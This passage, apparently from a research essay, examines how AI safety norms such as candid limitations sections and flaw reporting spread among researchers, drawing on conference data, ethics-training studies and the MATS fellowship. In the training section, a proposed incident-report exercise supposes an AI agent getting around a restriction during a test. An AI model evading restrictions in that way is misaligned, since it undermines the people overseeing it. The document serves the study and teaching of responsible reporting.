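Conferences have tried to make authors think about harm by requiring them to write about it. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement on its possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined all 1,898 papers accepted that year. The median statement was 138 words long, and authors used words related to "positive" more often than words related to "negative". About 10% opted out, for example by writing that the requirement did not apply to them. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications, which seems reasonable, since the conference allowed very theoretical papers to opt out.

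There was some enforcement. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers because a reviewer had raised concerns. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. But authors had little official guidance, and after a year NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that included a question about whether the paper discussed potential negative effects.

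Two major conferences on language processing, EMNLP and ACL, later required every paper to include a section on its limitations. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyze these sections in 16,067 papers from 2020 to 2025. Before the requirement, fewer than 10% of papers had a limitations section. The share was 97.8% at the first conference to require one, in 2022, and 100% by EMNLP 2025. Badges for open data changed psychologists' practices much more slowly, though a paragraph is also much easier to produce than a data set.

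The sections did come to cover more kinds of limitation, from an average of fewer than two in 2020 to about three in 2025, while their typical length stayed around 140 words. Authors also learned to soften the limitations they stated. Of the passages that weren't themselves limitations but came right after one, 40% described future work, compared with the 33% expected if the order were random. In 2025, 90 papers never stated a limitation outright, and some of these presented an untested case only as an area for future research. A student who reads a few recent papers can easily pick up this way of writing without learning to look for flaws.

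Authors admitted to a limited scope, such as having tested only a few models, in 57% of papers written entirely by authors at large companies, compared with 64% of papers with no authors from large companies. Company authors may be less candid, but they can also afford to test more models. Thaeprasit and colleagues acknowledge that their data show only what authors say, not whether it is true.

EMNLP authors must also complete a checklist on responsible research, and in 2025 the conference published the answers for the first time. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analyzed the checklists for 3,214 papers. In the main conference, 53% of authors dismissed the question of whether they had discussed potential risks. Authors who answer no to a question are supposed to explain why, but 45% of these explanations were blank or no more than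 ten words long.

Jinnath and Zhao's view that no author should dismiss the question about risks seems too strict. A paper on a slightly better way to split text into sentences may have no risk worth discussing, and five words may be enough to say so. To find out how many authors were careless, experts would have to read a sample of the papers and judge the risks. The contradictions are better evidence of carelessness. In 15.5% of the main-conference checklists, authors answered no to a general question and then yes to a more specific one that depended on it. For example, some said they had used no data sets or software and then said they had documented them.

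Far more authors dismissed the checklist's risk question in 2025 than opted out of the NeurIPS statement in 2020. The papers' subject doesn't obviously explain this, since language papers had longer statements than average in 2020. However, authors could fill those statements with benefits, while the checklist asks only about risks. They may also find it easier to tick a box than to leave a section nearly empty where every reader will see it.

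In many groups, a student probably fills in the checklist. The advisor can teach a norm by discussing the risk question with the student, but passing along last year's answers teaches the student that the checklist is a formality. Conference organizers would have trouble telling which of these happened.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Warning a company about a flaw is closer to a safety norm than anything authors write in a limitations section, but there are hardly any figures on how often researchers do it. The best evidence is about the obstacles to reporting. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers did not know where to report a flaw, and that AI researchers knew less than software security experts about the organizations that coordinate such reports. AI researchers seem to have adopted the software community's habit of looking for flaws without fully learning how that community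 handles the flaws it finds.

Someone who reports an AI flaw to the right company may still use the wrong form. Google's reward program for AI flaws defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports on only three. Eight of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared coordinate to some extent with other organizations, but recipients don't normally pass a report on to everyone affected. A researcher who discovers that a model will produce sexual images of children could commit a crime by attaching one as evidence, yet only one of the 12 systems offered guidance on this.

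Longpre and colleagues designed a form for reporting AI flaws, with advice from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. It has six required questions and can send one report to several companies and public databases. It should make reporting easier for a newcomer whose advisor has never done it. But a rise in reports would be hard to interpret, because researchers might be finding more flaws or reporting a larger share of those they find.

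Red-teaming papers could help, since each one describes flaws that somebody definitely found. A researcher could count how many of the 286 papers say that the authors warned the developers, and check how long they waited before publishing. The authors might exaggerate, so asking the companies for the dates would be a useful check. This method would still miss flaws that company employees find and never publish.

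### Who writes papers with whom

The closest thing to a map of relationships in AI safety is a network of coauthors. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They examined how much safety researchers, who often study how to control advanced systems, work with ethics researchers, who focus on present harms such as discrimination. They found that 83% of collaborations were within one community, and that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of coauthors linking the two communities.

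The split matters for norms because the two communities may define careful work differently. A student in a safety group might learn to check whether a model deceives its users but not whether it treats them fairly. However, most of the dependence on a few people comes from the general shape of the network rather than from the split. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 1% still lay on 53% of the chains. About half the authors in the network had also used terms from both fields in their work, which suggests that ideas spread between the fields more easily than collaborations form.

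The network leaves out everyone with only one paper in the collection, which removes 78% of the authors and presumably most of the beginners. This seriously limits its use for studying newcomers. It also doesn't record who advised whom, so two coauthors may be a student and an advisor, two students, or two professors.

### What a study of advisors would need

No study seems to have traced a safety norm from advisors to their students in AI. A researcher could make a modest first attempt with public data by matching authors in the language conferences to an academic genealogy, then checking whether former students' limitations sections and checklists resemble their advisors' more than those of unrelated authors in the same subfield. Manzo did much the same for writing style. The comparison should use only papers that the students wrote after leaving and without the advisor, who might otherwise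 have written those parts. It would show whether students inherit their advisors' way of writing about limitations, and might also show whether they inherit their candor.

A study of conduct would need records that nobody has yet compiled. It would have to identify who actually supervised each student, including company managers and program mentors. To separate influence from selection, it would also need the student's answers to a questionnaire completed before the two met. It would need to record what both of them did when they found a flaw or had a model to release. It would also have to follow students into their next jobs, because a habit they drop after moving probably depended on the people they used to work with.

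The study would also have to be fairly large. Suppose 40% of careful advisors' former students warn a developer before publishing a flaw, compared with 30% of other advisors' former students. A simple comparison would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if many of them shared an advisor. The three leading conferences have published only 286 red-teaming papers since 2019, so their lead authors would be too few. A researcher would have to add people who publish elsewhere, or study a more common behavior, such as reporting a failed test.

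## What training programs can change

A training program chooses which newcomers to admit, who supervises them and what they practice, sometimes for a hundred people at once. No single advisor has that much control, so programs are a natural place to try to strengthen a safety norm. They could also run experiments that would be nearly impossible with ordinary doctorates. But most of the evidence so far on teaching good conduct comes from university courses in research ethics, which take a few hours or days and reach far more people than a fellowship does.

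### Ethics courses and what they improve

Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, combined 75 results from 30 studies of such courses. They expressed each result as a *standardized mean difference*, the gap between trained and untrained people's scores divided by the standard deviation. The last column of the table shows how many untrained people the average trained person would outscore, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

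| What the test measured | Average effect | Results | People | Untrained people outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of rules and concepts | 0.64 | 28 | 1,086 | 74% |
| Judgment about ethical problems | 0.41 | 23 | 803 | 66% |
| Noticing ethical problems | 0.42 | 13 | 407 | 66% |
| Attitudes | 0.46 | 6 | 184 | 68% |
| Behavior | 0.69 | 5 | 121 | 75% |

The largest effect in the table is on behavior, but that result is the least trustworthy. It is based on 121 people, and Katsarov and colleagues counted planned actions and people's confidence in their own abilities as behavior. One measure was how carelessly people filled in a questionnaire. None of these measures comes close to observing someone decide whether to report a flaw.

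The evidence that training improves knowledge is much stronger, although studies without a control group may have exaggerated the gains. These gains also matter least for safety. One test, for example, asked which item on a list does *not* count as a contribution to a paper. A student can quickly learn the answer and still give authorship to a department head who didn't contribute.

Crean, Gordijn and Kearns (2024), in *Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching*, reviewed 86 publications and found contradictory evidence on whether teaching improves conduct. Thirteen publications offered evidence that it does, and eight offered evidence that it can't. Most studies relied on self-reports. Crean and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of participants believed they were honest and trustworthy, while 73% admitted that they had recently lied or cheated.

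Teaching may even backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* found no support for its main hypothesis, and found only a tendency for the intervention to make researchers rationalize such practices. The paper also cites research in which ethics training left people overconfident about handling problems. An AI researcher who has passed a safety course could similarly feel qualified to decide alone that a model needs no further tests.

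### Ten years of new doctoral candidates in Oslo

In *Research Integrity Attitudes and Behaviors are Difficult to alter*, Hofmann, Thoresen and Holm (2023) surveyed 536 first-year doctoral candidates at the University of Oslo's Faculty of Medicine between 2010 and 2020 and found that attitudes to research integrity barely changed. Training in research integrity is compulsory there for master's and doctoral students, and the Norwegian media had covered several misconduct scandals. If courses changed a whole faculty's attitudes, the change should have shown up over a decade.

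This is weaker evidence against courses than it looks. The survey reached a new group of first-years each time, so the trend mostly reflects the attitudes students brought to the doctorate. There was also little room for improvement, since first-years averaged 26.9 out of 30 on a scale of general attitudes and nearly all already agreed that altering data to improve a result is wrong.

They were less strict about trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that this is never appropriate averaged only 3.8. Answers to this question did change significantly over the decade, and people who had just finished a doctorate were stricter, averaging 4.3 in 2016 and 4.2 in 2019. Perhaps they learned to be stricter during the doctorate. But only half of the 2019 graduates replied, and the least careful students may have been less likely to finish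 or to reply.

Some of what graduates lacked would be easy to teach. Of the 94 who replied in 2019, 12 disagreed that they had known whom to ask about research integrity. Fewer than a third of the first-years knew of their department's written policies. AI researchers who don't know where to report a flaw have much the same problem, which a program could solve by giving them a page of names and addresses.

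### Practicing an incident report

How a course is taught seems to matter more than its length. Katsarov and colleagues compared courses where students discuss cases from a distance with courses where they imagine handling a problem themselves, including the pressure and emotions involved. The personal approach had an average effect of 0.63 on judgment, versus 0.13 for ordinary case discussion, and also worked better for knowledge. Yet in a European survey of 99 people who teach research integrity, half considered case discussion the best method.

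The true advantage is probably smaller. The comparison for judgment uses only 23 results, and Katsarov and colleagues picked their final statistical models from hundreds they had tried. But the personal approach did better on every kind of outcome they compared, and it is not expensive to try.

An AI training program could give each fellow the logs of a test in which an AI agent got around a restriction. The fellow would have an hour to decide whom to tell and which details to leave out, and then write the report. To make the choice uncomfortable, the scenario could specify that the fellow's own code caused the failure, or that reporting it would delay a paper due the next day. A mentor who has filed real reports would then review the draft.

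It may be best to give fellows the official reporting form only after they have tried the problem themselves. Overall, courses that presented no ethical guidelines tended to do better than courses that covered them superficially. Katsarov and colleagues suggest that people think less when they get the solution first, or that they resist being told what to conclude. The exception was knowledge of the rules, which students learned better when they had to apply them. Comparing their result with the form afterwards would let fellows think for themselves first and still practice applying the rules.

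If each review took half an hour, 120 fellows would need 60 hours of mentors' time. Some fellows could practice on real discoveries. MATS describes a joint project with Anthropic's fellowship in which fellows tested AI agents on 2,849 recently launched smart contracts, programs that handle money on a blockchain. The agents found two previously unknown flaws. Anyone on such a project has to think about whom to warn and how much to publish, and can watch an experienced researcher do the same.

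Not knowing how to report a problem is a common excuse for not reporting it. One training exercise could remove that excuse, though it won't make anyone brave enough to delay a product launch.

### Teaching the people who supervise

Most courses leave supervisors out. *America COMPETES at 5 years* examined the ethics training plans of research-intensive US universities and found that 86% taught trainees only once. None required the head of a laboratory to take part, discuss the course with trainees or even know what it covered. A student could return from a good course to a supervisor who had never heard of the practice it recommended. Students can do some of the teaching themselves, as the safety teams in chemistry departments show, but they can't easily overrule a supervisor.

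Hofmann and colleagues conclude that universities should train supervisors and other senior scientists as well. *Leading by example* (2025) considers what that training should cover. Supervisors are role models whether they want to be or not, and the usual view is that they need good character, such as honesty and respect for others. The paper argues that they also need technical skills, such as managing data or preregistering a study, and that many lack these skills because only their students had to take a course. It quotes one supervisor who said of research integrity, "I got it from my students."

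Skilled supervisors can still teach badly. In one of the paper's examples, a supervisor preregisters every study but never openly discusses why, so students see it as one more rule. In another, a supervisor does excellent research but doesn't notice how much power a senior person has in a conversation, and students never learn to question anything. A mentor in AI might likewise run every safety test while their fellows avoid telling them about mistakes.

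Tamarinde Haven, who led the study on supervisors and data sharing, also asked focus groups how supervisors can encourage responsible research. According to *“It takes two flints…” Insights into PhD supervision for responsible research*, a summary by the Dutch doctoral candidates' network PNN, the 2025 study recommends that supervisors make ethics a normal topic of conversation, discuss whether the research is relevant, and build enough trust for students to bring up dilemmas and mistakes.

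Focus groups can identify what people value in a supervisor, but they can't show that supervisors who learn these habits produce more careful students. *Leading by example* presents an argument rather than a trial, and it notes that few training programs for supervisors exist. A program with 100 mentors could test the idea by training a random half of them and comparing the conduct of the two groups' fellows. A full day's training for 50 mentors would take 50 days of work from some of the field's scarcest people, which is a good reason to run the trial before training everyone.

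The paper also recommends assignments that supervisors and students do together, which would cost less. If a mentor and a fellow each wrote a report on the same incident and then compared the two, the mentor would get some training too, and the fellow would learn what the mentor considers worth reporting.

### How MATS works

MATS, the program behind the interviews on the supervisor shortage, is among the best documented fellowships in AI safety. Its fellows spend about 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a research project. Each has a mentor, often from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and a research manager who helps them plan the work and make steady progress. MATS's *Summer 2026* puts that cohort at 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest so far. In 2026 MATS began running three fellowships a year.

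According to MATS, each fellow in its next cohorts will get a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing, plus housing and meals. For 120 fellows, the stipends and computing alone would come to about $5.2 million. An incident exercise or a good handbook costs almost nothing by comparison. Much more money depends on whom the program admits and which mentors it gives them.

Other programs overlap with MATS. MATS and Anthropic's fellowship ran the smart contract project together. Naci Cankaya, who studies ways to verify how people use AI, worked with one mentor at a program called SPAR and another at MATS. Another former fellow said in a MATS survey that a program called ARENA had improved their machine learning skills. If one of these people later handles a flaw well, several programs could have contributed.

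### Whom to admit

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort, and about 120 received offers. MATS (2026) analyzed its own records to see whether applications predict how mentors later rate the fellows. In three earlier cohorts, everything in the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relationship with the ratings.

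The coding test's limited predictive power is partly unavoidable, because applicants with poor scores mostly didn't get in unless they had other strengths. The test might have predicted more if MATS had admitted applicants at random. Still, the result suggests that a program can't pick out the best researchers very precisely, let alone the most careful ones. The average mentor rating also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 as the admissions process changed. According to the analysis, this suggests that the quality of applicants sets the limit, although mentors may simply give most cohorts about a 7.

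A training program may do more to spread a safety norm by teaching it to people who lack it than by admitting people who already hold it. In the simple growth model, 20% of newcomers arrived with the norm, and the long-run share who held it was 56%. Suppose a program trains one newcomer in 20. If it admits only people who already hold the norm and would have joined the field anyway, the long-run share stays at 56%. If it admits a typical mix and teaches the norm to all of them, the share of newcomers who start work with the norm rises from 20% to 24%, and the long-run share rises to 61%.

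In the Stanford experiment with randomly assigned mentors, the students with the least earlier exposure to startups changed the most. A fellowship that wants to change conduct should probably reserve some places for skilled engineers who know little about AI safety. Reserving these places would cost nothing extra, but people with little interest in safety may be harder to teach or may leave the field, and the program's job placement figures might get worse.

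### Which mentors, and how many fellows each

With 120 fellows and 100 mentors, MATS has far fewer fellows per mentor than most university groups have students per advisor. It could have expanded faster. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept about 80. This can be consistent with the shortage of supervisors, because someone who will guide two fellows for 12 weeks may have no time to manage two employees for years.

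Because mentors compete for fellows, MATS can be selective. It asks experts about the quality of prospective mentors' proposed research. It could also ask mentors how they handled the last flaw they found, and check with the company they reported it to. Mentors who routinely publish attacks without warning would then have to change that practice or expect fewer fellows, even if their proposed research was excellent.

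In a 2024 MATS survey of former fellows, mentors who provided less value generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. Fellows also learned from each other, and 82% said their peers were a significant or the most valuable part of the program, compared with 72% for mentorship. One careful fellow in a shared office may therefore influence several others. Research managers could do the same because each sees many projects, and training a handful of them would be much cheaper than training 100 mentors.

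Training programs could use mentors' ratings to reward careful work, but the ratings currently measure other things. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* lists four ratings, for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment", which is roughly how far a fellow shares the program's goals. A fellow could score 10 on all four without ever having reported a failed test. Adding a rating for carefulness might not help much, because the four ratings tend to rise and fall together. A single factor explains 60–70% of the variation, which suggests that mentors form one overall impression that influences every rating.

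Programs would do better to ask mentors for specific facts, such as whether the fellow reported results that hurt the project, and for an example. Employers might read the answers, since some of the hiring managers MATS Research interviewed wanted a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering qualities such as independence and research taste. If that evaluation also described how the fellow handled mistakes, being candid could help fellows get jobs. Some would then be candid mainly for show, so examples a mentor can verify would be more useful than general praise.

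### After the program

Twelve weeks is short, and evidence from medical schools suggests that people tend to adopt the norms of their new workplace. MATS already offers an extension of 6 to 12 months for fellows to continue their research, and more than 80% get into it. The extension is expensive, but it gives fellows time to see a project go wrong, which may never happen in 12 weeks.

Most support after the fellowship could cost little. A former fellow who finds a flaw in the first month of a job needs someone to ask for advice. A former mentor could help, but many mentors work for competing companies, so an Anthropic employee often couldn't tell a mentor at OpenAI what the flaw was. They could still discuss how to raise a problem with a manager or whether to put it in writing. For questions that a competitor shouldn't hear, a program could also keep one person on staff or a lawyer on call.

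Regular meetings might help too. In *Research integrity in practice* (Evans and van der Steen, 2026), end-of-life care researchers reflected on integrity training that was part of their own research program. Evans and van der Steen conclude that ongoing learning with colleagues is important. Their evidence is participants' own reports, so it shows more about how people experienced the training than about what it changed.

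### What the 80% figure counts

The best-known result of any AI safety fellowship is MATS's own 2025 figure that about 80% of alumni who finished the program before 2025 work in AI safety. By December 2026, MATS gave 75% on its website for those who had finished before 2026. The later group includes newer alumni, who have had less time to find a job, but some older alumni may also have left the field.

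Of the 72 alumni who answered the 2024 survey, 78% were doing alignment research, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. But only 46% of alumni answered. The true share would have been 36% if none of the others worked on alignment, and 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news are usually more willing to answer. MATS later analyzed another survey, which 123 alumni answered in 2025. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound.

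We also don't know how many of these people would have worked in AI safety anyway. A fairer comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed a place. In 2026 MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 other people on a waiting list. In 2028 it could ask both groups where they work and how they handle flaws. The lowest-ranked people who got offers were probably much like the highest-ranked people on the waiting list.

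Even an accurate count of jobs would not measure norms, because a researcher at a safety organization may publish an attack without warning anyone, and an engineer on a product team may insist on every test. When the 2025 survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger resume and 24 professional connections. These are good reasons to attend a fellowship, but they aren't evidence of what alumni do when a test fails.

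### Objections to the programs

Fellowships may mostly collect people who are already convinced. MATS scores applicants partly on how well their ideas about reducing AI risk match its own, and 30% of the alumni in the 2024 survey said they would have taken part without any stipend. Such people would probably care about safety even without a fellowship. But they may not know how to report a flaw or when to withhold a result, so a program can still be useful to them.

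Programs may also spread one school's views. One alumnus said the most valuable part of MATS was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", and another described learning about the field as a process of osmosis. Both meant this as praise, but a fellow can absorb a mentor's mistakes in the same way. MATS tries to limit the problem by having over 100 mentors and consulting people with different perspectives when it chooses them. But it looks for those perspectives within the part of the field that worries about existential risk, so a fellow might hear several views on how to control a superhuman system without meeting anyone who tests AI systems for discrimination.

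Researchers who disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction can still share some safety norms, such as telling a company about a flaw before telling the public. A training program could invite a few mentors from software security or AI ethics to teach such practices without settling that dispute.

The third objection is that fellowships supply skilled staff to companies that are racing to build more powerful AI. In the 2024 survey, only one respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities. MATS later mentioned two more who had answered too late to be counted. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of those two described the job as "alignment and pretraining".

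Safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work. Safety researchers can make a model reliable enough to sell, which brings in money for the next one. The usual reply is that companies will build these models anyway, so it is better to have careful people inside. This is reasonable if those people stay careful, but the evidence on coworkers suggests that many would adapt to their team. Job titles don't show whether they have, so someone would have to find out what former fellows do a year or two into their jobs. A safety program's own survey may give a skewed picture, because people who don't answer may be more likely to work on capabilities.

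### A trial with partly random mentors

MATS already asks mentors and applicants to rank each other before it makes offers. When two applicants would each be happy with either of two mentors, and both mentors would accept either applicant, MATS could easily toss a coin to decide who works with whom. Nobody would get a mentor they had rejected, though some people would get their second choice. Random assignment has worked in ethics training before. In *Building research capacity in Botswana*, Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned university faculty and ethics committee members to one of two online versions of a semester-long course.

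Before randomly assigning fellows to mentors, the researchers running the trial would classify the mentors by their past conduct, such as how often they had warned developers before publishing a flaw. They would then compare fellows assigned to careful mentors with the other fellows. Careful mentors may also be older or work at different companies, so the comparison would include the effects of those differences as well as carefulness. To measure the effect of carefulness alone, the researchers would need to train a random half of the mentors to be more careful.

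Researchers should measure fellows' conduct before the program, at its end and a year into their next job. Each time, fellows could spend a paid day testing a model that contains a planted flaw. They would know that the exercise assesses their research, but not that it also assesses whether and how they report the flaw. Raters who don't know which mentor a fellow had would record whether the fellow reported the flaw, to whom, and whether the report gave away dangerous details. Because people may behave well in an exercise but not at work, the researchers should also ask developers for the dates of fellows' real reports, with the fellows' permission. Employers will refuse to share some of these dates.

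A year later, fellows will differ in how careful their colleagues are. Adjusting for this difference could hide part of a mentor's influence, since a careful mentor may affect which jobs a fellow applies for. The main analysis should group all fellows by the mentor they randomly drew, including those who switched mentors or left the field. Information about colleagues would then help explain the result.

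The number of fellows needed depends on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

people, where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the shares in the two groups who report the flaw. If 40% of one group and 60% of the other report it, *n* is about 94. If the shares are 45% and 55%, *n* is about 390, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

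Fellows who share a mentor tend to be alike, so each additional one adds less information. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of fellows per mentor and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). If each mentor took four fellows during the trial and ρ were 0.1, the trial would need 30% more people. The trial would also lose touch with some fellows, and the last column of the table assumes that a quarter can't be reached a year into their next job.

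| Share reporting the flaw | Fellows per group | With four per mentor | Allowing for lost contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 94 | 122 | 163 |
| 45% and 55% | 390 | 507 | 676 |

If MATS admitted 120 people three times a year and half of them could be randomly assigned, the trial would have 180 participants a year. MATS could recruit enough people to detect the larger difference in a little under two years, but detecting the smaller one would take seven and a half. The smaller difference is more realistic, since a few hours with entrepreneur mentors made a difference of 9 points in the Stanford experiment. Twelve weeks with a mentor might do more, but 20 points would be too much to count on. Several fellowships would probably have to run the trial together.

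A trial of the incident exercise would be easier. MATS could assign the exercise at random among each mentor's fellows, so that both groups had similar mentors, and all 360 people a year could take part. Allowing for the same loss of contact, the trial would need about 1,040 people, or three years of fellows, to detect a difference of 10 points. The main difficulty is that fellows share offices and often housing, so some of those who weren't assigned the exercise would learn about it from those who were. This would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.
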